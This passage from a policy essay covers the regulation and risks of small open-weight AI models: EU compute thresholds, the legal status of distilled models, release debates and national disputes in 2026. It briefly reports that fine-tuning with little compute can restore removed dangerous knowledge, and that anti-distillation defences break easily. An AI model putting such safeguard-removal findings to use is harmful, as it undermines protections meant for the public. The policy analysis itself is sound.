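The law also applies to what people do with a model, wherever it runs. Breaking into a computer is a crime even if a local agent carries it out. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new EU ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban, which has a compliance date of 2 December 2026, covers companies that supply such systems and "deployers" who use them for this purpose. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the relevant law for a private person is usually national criminal law. In either case, when the model runs locally, the authorities have to learn of the offence without a provider's logs.

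### Four meanings of democratisation

Supporters of open models often say that these models democratise AI. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75 per cent of the papers it examined on democratisation never stated its goal, and that the rest mostly meant wider access and use. Seger and colleagues separate four meanings: more people using AI, more people helping to develop it, wider sharing of its profits, and a wider say in decisions about it. Small open-weight models advance some of these much more than others.

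Small open-weight models widen access for people who need privacy, work offline or live where a provider offers no service. But running one takes a good graphics card or a laptop with plenty of memory, whereas people can use a closed chatbot on any phone. A free account with a closed provider may therefore reach more people than a free download, though the provider can change the terms.

Small models do best at letting more people develop AI. Jayadas and colleagues trained a search agent for about $120 to $140, which a student project could afford. Organisations also build on larger open models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten based its Japanese model on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is a modified Qwen. Such countries can adapt a model to their own languages without paying for the original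 training, but they still depend on a foreign company for the next version and much of the improvement it brings.

Open weights lower prices for users more clearly than they spread profits. Manhattan Institute points out that any company with servers can sell access to an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The remaining profit goes largely to whoever owns the servers or makes the chips. Some developers, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, get a share through revenue-sharing deals with large American cloud companies, according to Xataka's *Entre expandir sus modelos de IA por todo el mundo o protegerlos*. None of this distributes money to the public, which would take something like the taxes or binding donations that Seger and colleagues discuss.

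Someone who downloads a model has complete control over that copy but no say in anything else, including whether there will be a next version. People who might be harmed by someone else's use of the model have no say either. Seger and colleagues think this fourth meaning of democratization, giving the public a say, should take precedence, because the public might choose to restrict some models, as it does some medicines. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which drew on public input, as an early step in this direction. A closed developer can therefore consult the public more than an open one does, but it can also ignore the answer, and customers who leave can't take a copy of the model with them.

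### Why compute thresholds miss small models

Legislators needed a way to identify powerful models before anyone had tested them, and several chose the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The usual estimate is

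training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A dense 30-billion-parameter model trained on that many tokens would need 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) = 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 65 per cent of the EU threshold. For a mixture of experts, the estimate counts only the parameters that each token uses, so a 30-billion-parameter model that uses 3 billion per token would need 6.5 × 10²³ operations, about one fifteenth of the threshold.

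Small models may eventually cross the EU's regulatory threshold. A dense 30-billion-parameter model would do so if trained on 56 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open models had been growing 3.1-fold a year. But regulators may raise the threshold first. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass it and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

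Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. DeepSeek's large model R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, and generating a token takes about two operations per parameter used. Even if all 800,000 training samples had been as long as R1's average reasoning on competition problems, generating them would have taken only about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/20,000 of the EU threshold. Those samples were enough to bring a 32-billion-parameter student close to R1's scores. A count of training operations also excludes later improvements, such as when an owner gives the model a search tool, a better harness or a week to work.

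The EU can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level, so the standard rises as the most advanced models improve. A small model that matches last year's best closed model would therefore rarely qualify, even if last year's model could already help someone do serious harm.

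### How the law treats open and distilled models

Developers of small open models still have some duties under EU law. The Commission normally counts a model as "general-purpose" if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations. Both 30-billion-parameter examples above meet these criteria. Open-source developers are exempt from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if they are based elsewhere. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

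To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and its licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A research-only licence would not qualify, nor would one that requires large companies to ask for permission, like the licences of Meta's older Llama models. Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but it uses them in enforcement. It has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, though Mayer Brown notes that developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not these rules.

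The legal status of a distilled model depends largely on who owns the teacher model. Under the guidelines, anything a developer does to its own model after the main pretraining run belongs to the same model, and the Commission mentions distillation and quantisation among the techniques that make it harder to tell one model from another. If this rule covers Meta's small model, Muse Glimmer, then it shares the legal status of Muse Spark and could lose the open-source exemption if Muse Spark poses systemic risk. But Muse Glimmer also had its own pretraining run, which would normally make it a new model, and the guidelines do not settle such a case.

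An organisation that modifies another's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission normally takes this to mean using more than a third of the original training computation, and few modifications come near that. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models, they used up to 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion used in the original training. A retraining run that removes a safeguard can therefore be 600 times too small to meet the indicative threshold.

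The American state laws set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It has no exemption for open weights, but training a dense 30-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes only about a fifteenth of the threshold number of operations. The count includes operations used for later changes to an existing model. A student model trained from scratch is arguably a separate model, in which case its teacher's training would not count.

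New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Training the dense model above would cost about $11 million, at $2.50 an hour for a data-centre card that achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so that version would have covered a distilled model of that kind. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so summaries of the 2025 version may not reflect the final rules on distillation.

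### The arguments for and against release

Supporters of open release emphasise independence. An article on Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model and can't all afford to depend on expensive closed ones. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-model company Stability AI, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". The June shutdown of Anthropic's models supports their case, because customers lost a service overnight through a decision they had no part in. Critics usually reply that open weights shift dependence from the provider to whoever trains the next version. A good test would be how well users manage after a developer stops publishing new models. If they fell behind within a few months, the independence would be worth much less than it seems.

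Critics answer that release is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes this point about advanced open models and adds that users can bypass their safeguards, though it rejects a simple choice between open and closed. UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. A developer that underestimates a model can correct the mistake if it offers the model only through an API, but not if it has published the weights.

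But a provider's oversight does not always work. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed AI to plan attacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but suggested testing all powerful models. There would be less reason to worry about releasing model weights if a safeguard survived determined retraining, or if investigators found that closed models were involved in serious attacks as often as open ones after adjusting for usage. There would be more reason to worry if attackers banned by providers regularly moved to local models.

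A third group would count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with search engines, existing software and other models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for this measure over total risk. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if many videos already do the same. The paper also found that the research available at the time was insufficient to measure marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, so its argument did not establish that open models were safe.

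The argument has a weakness when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by 2 percentage points, each increase looks negligible, but together they add 20 points. Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest competing model would solve this. The most useful experiment would give three similar groups of novices a search engine, and also give the second group an older open model and the third group the new one. A clear difference between the second and third groups should persuade people who dismiss the risk. People who fear the risk should be reassured if repeated experiments find no clear difference.

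Another argument is that the capability lag gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI describes the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as a window in which defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses. It estimates this lag at 4 to 7 months, so an ability that appears in a closed model in January would reach the large open models between May and August. It might reach home computers around the following January, if the one-year lag on Epoch AI's general index also holds for cybersecurity.

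The window helps only defenders who can use the closed models and act on what they find, and the June directive took two of those models away from defenders too. Even a year may be too little for a hospital or a water company with old equipment. The window is also little help with flaws nobody has found yet. When GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks, defenders depended on when the browser update arrived, and a general warning about AI months earlier would not have changed that. Figures on how quickly organisations install important security updates would show whether the preparation argument is realistic. If most took longer than the window, the case for delaying the release of dangerous models would be stronger.

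### Limits on distillation

The lag also depends on how easily open developers can train their models on the outputs of closed ones, a practice called distillation. Closed providers forbid it in their terms of service and commonly hide a model's full reasoning and token probabilities. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes measures Anthropic took in October 2026, when it reported industrial-scale distillation attempts. One measure stops users from altering earlier turns of a conversation, because doing so could help them extract the model's reasoning. Another separates older models from newer ones.

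Such measures can make large-scale copying slower and more expensive, but they are less likely to stop a developer who needs only a few good examples. Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter model with 1,000 solutions from Gemini, which an ordinary customer might request in a week. Javaheri and colleagues found that defences against distillation break easily once the student model is trained with reinforcement learning. A developer can also avoid closed providers by using a large open model as the teacher.

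According to the Manhattan Institute, fear of distillation is one reason the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models. The institute proposes letting laboratories cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking competition law if they regularly publish capable models that have passed independent risk tests. Small developers would then have more models to distill from, but the laboratories would have to give up some of the secrecy that protects their lead.

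### The dispute over open releases in 2026

In the United States, the argument has been mainly about Chinese models. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. That month, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any over distillation.

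The administration has since considered a milder step, requiring companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for customer service. If a company ran a small model on its own machines, officials would have no provider to ask, so they would largely depend on the company's honesty.

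A voluntary White House review of cybersecurity risks would leave out open-weight models, according to three unnamed people cited by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The White House had not published the plan. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models might have to undergo review later if their capabilities jump. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes both a ban and the exemption, because ordinary use of open models also carries foreseeable risks. Small models would probably escape the review even without the exemption, because the review concerns models with the most advanced cyber abilities.

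Some of the disagreement is economic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that open weights discourage investment in frontier models because developers earn less when anyone can offer an equivalent cheaply. ICLE's *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that he misunderstands how markets create value and that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. The Just Security article argues against restrictions on strategic grounds, saying that closing American open models would send their users to Chinese ones.

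China's government also has doubts about openness. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported government talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the speech also called for security and "controllability", and concludes that China had not yet decided how to balance these goals with openness.

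In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of its most advanced models. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists the technical criteria as 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. The controls would not apply to API access. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft excludes open-source technology already in the public domain and offers automatic licences for some other open exports. The Straits Times describes the use of "important data" in training as a further condition for the 2-trillion-parameter test, while Shivam treats it as a separate ground for control. The consultation ended on 15 November, but a temporary registration requirement took effect on 16 October.

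A 27-billion-parameter model is far below China's proposed limit of about 2 trillion parameters, so the size test would not apply to it. The top-ten test might, because it considers usage as well as performance, and small Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. Small models could be affected more by limits on the larger teacher models used to train them. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. If China kept the weights of such models within the country, developers elsewhere would lose access to the token probabilities that on-policy distillation relies on.

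The dispute in the EU is narrower and is mainly about where to set the 10²⁵ threshold. Raising it would exempt more large open models from the systemic-risk duties. Small open models would still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.
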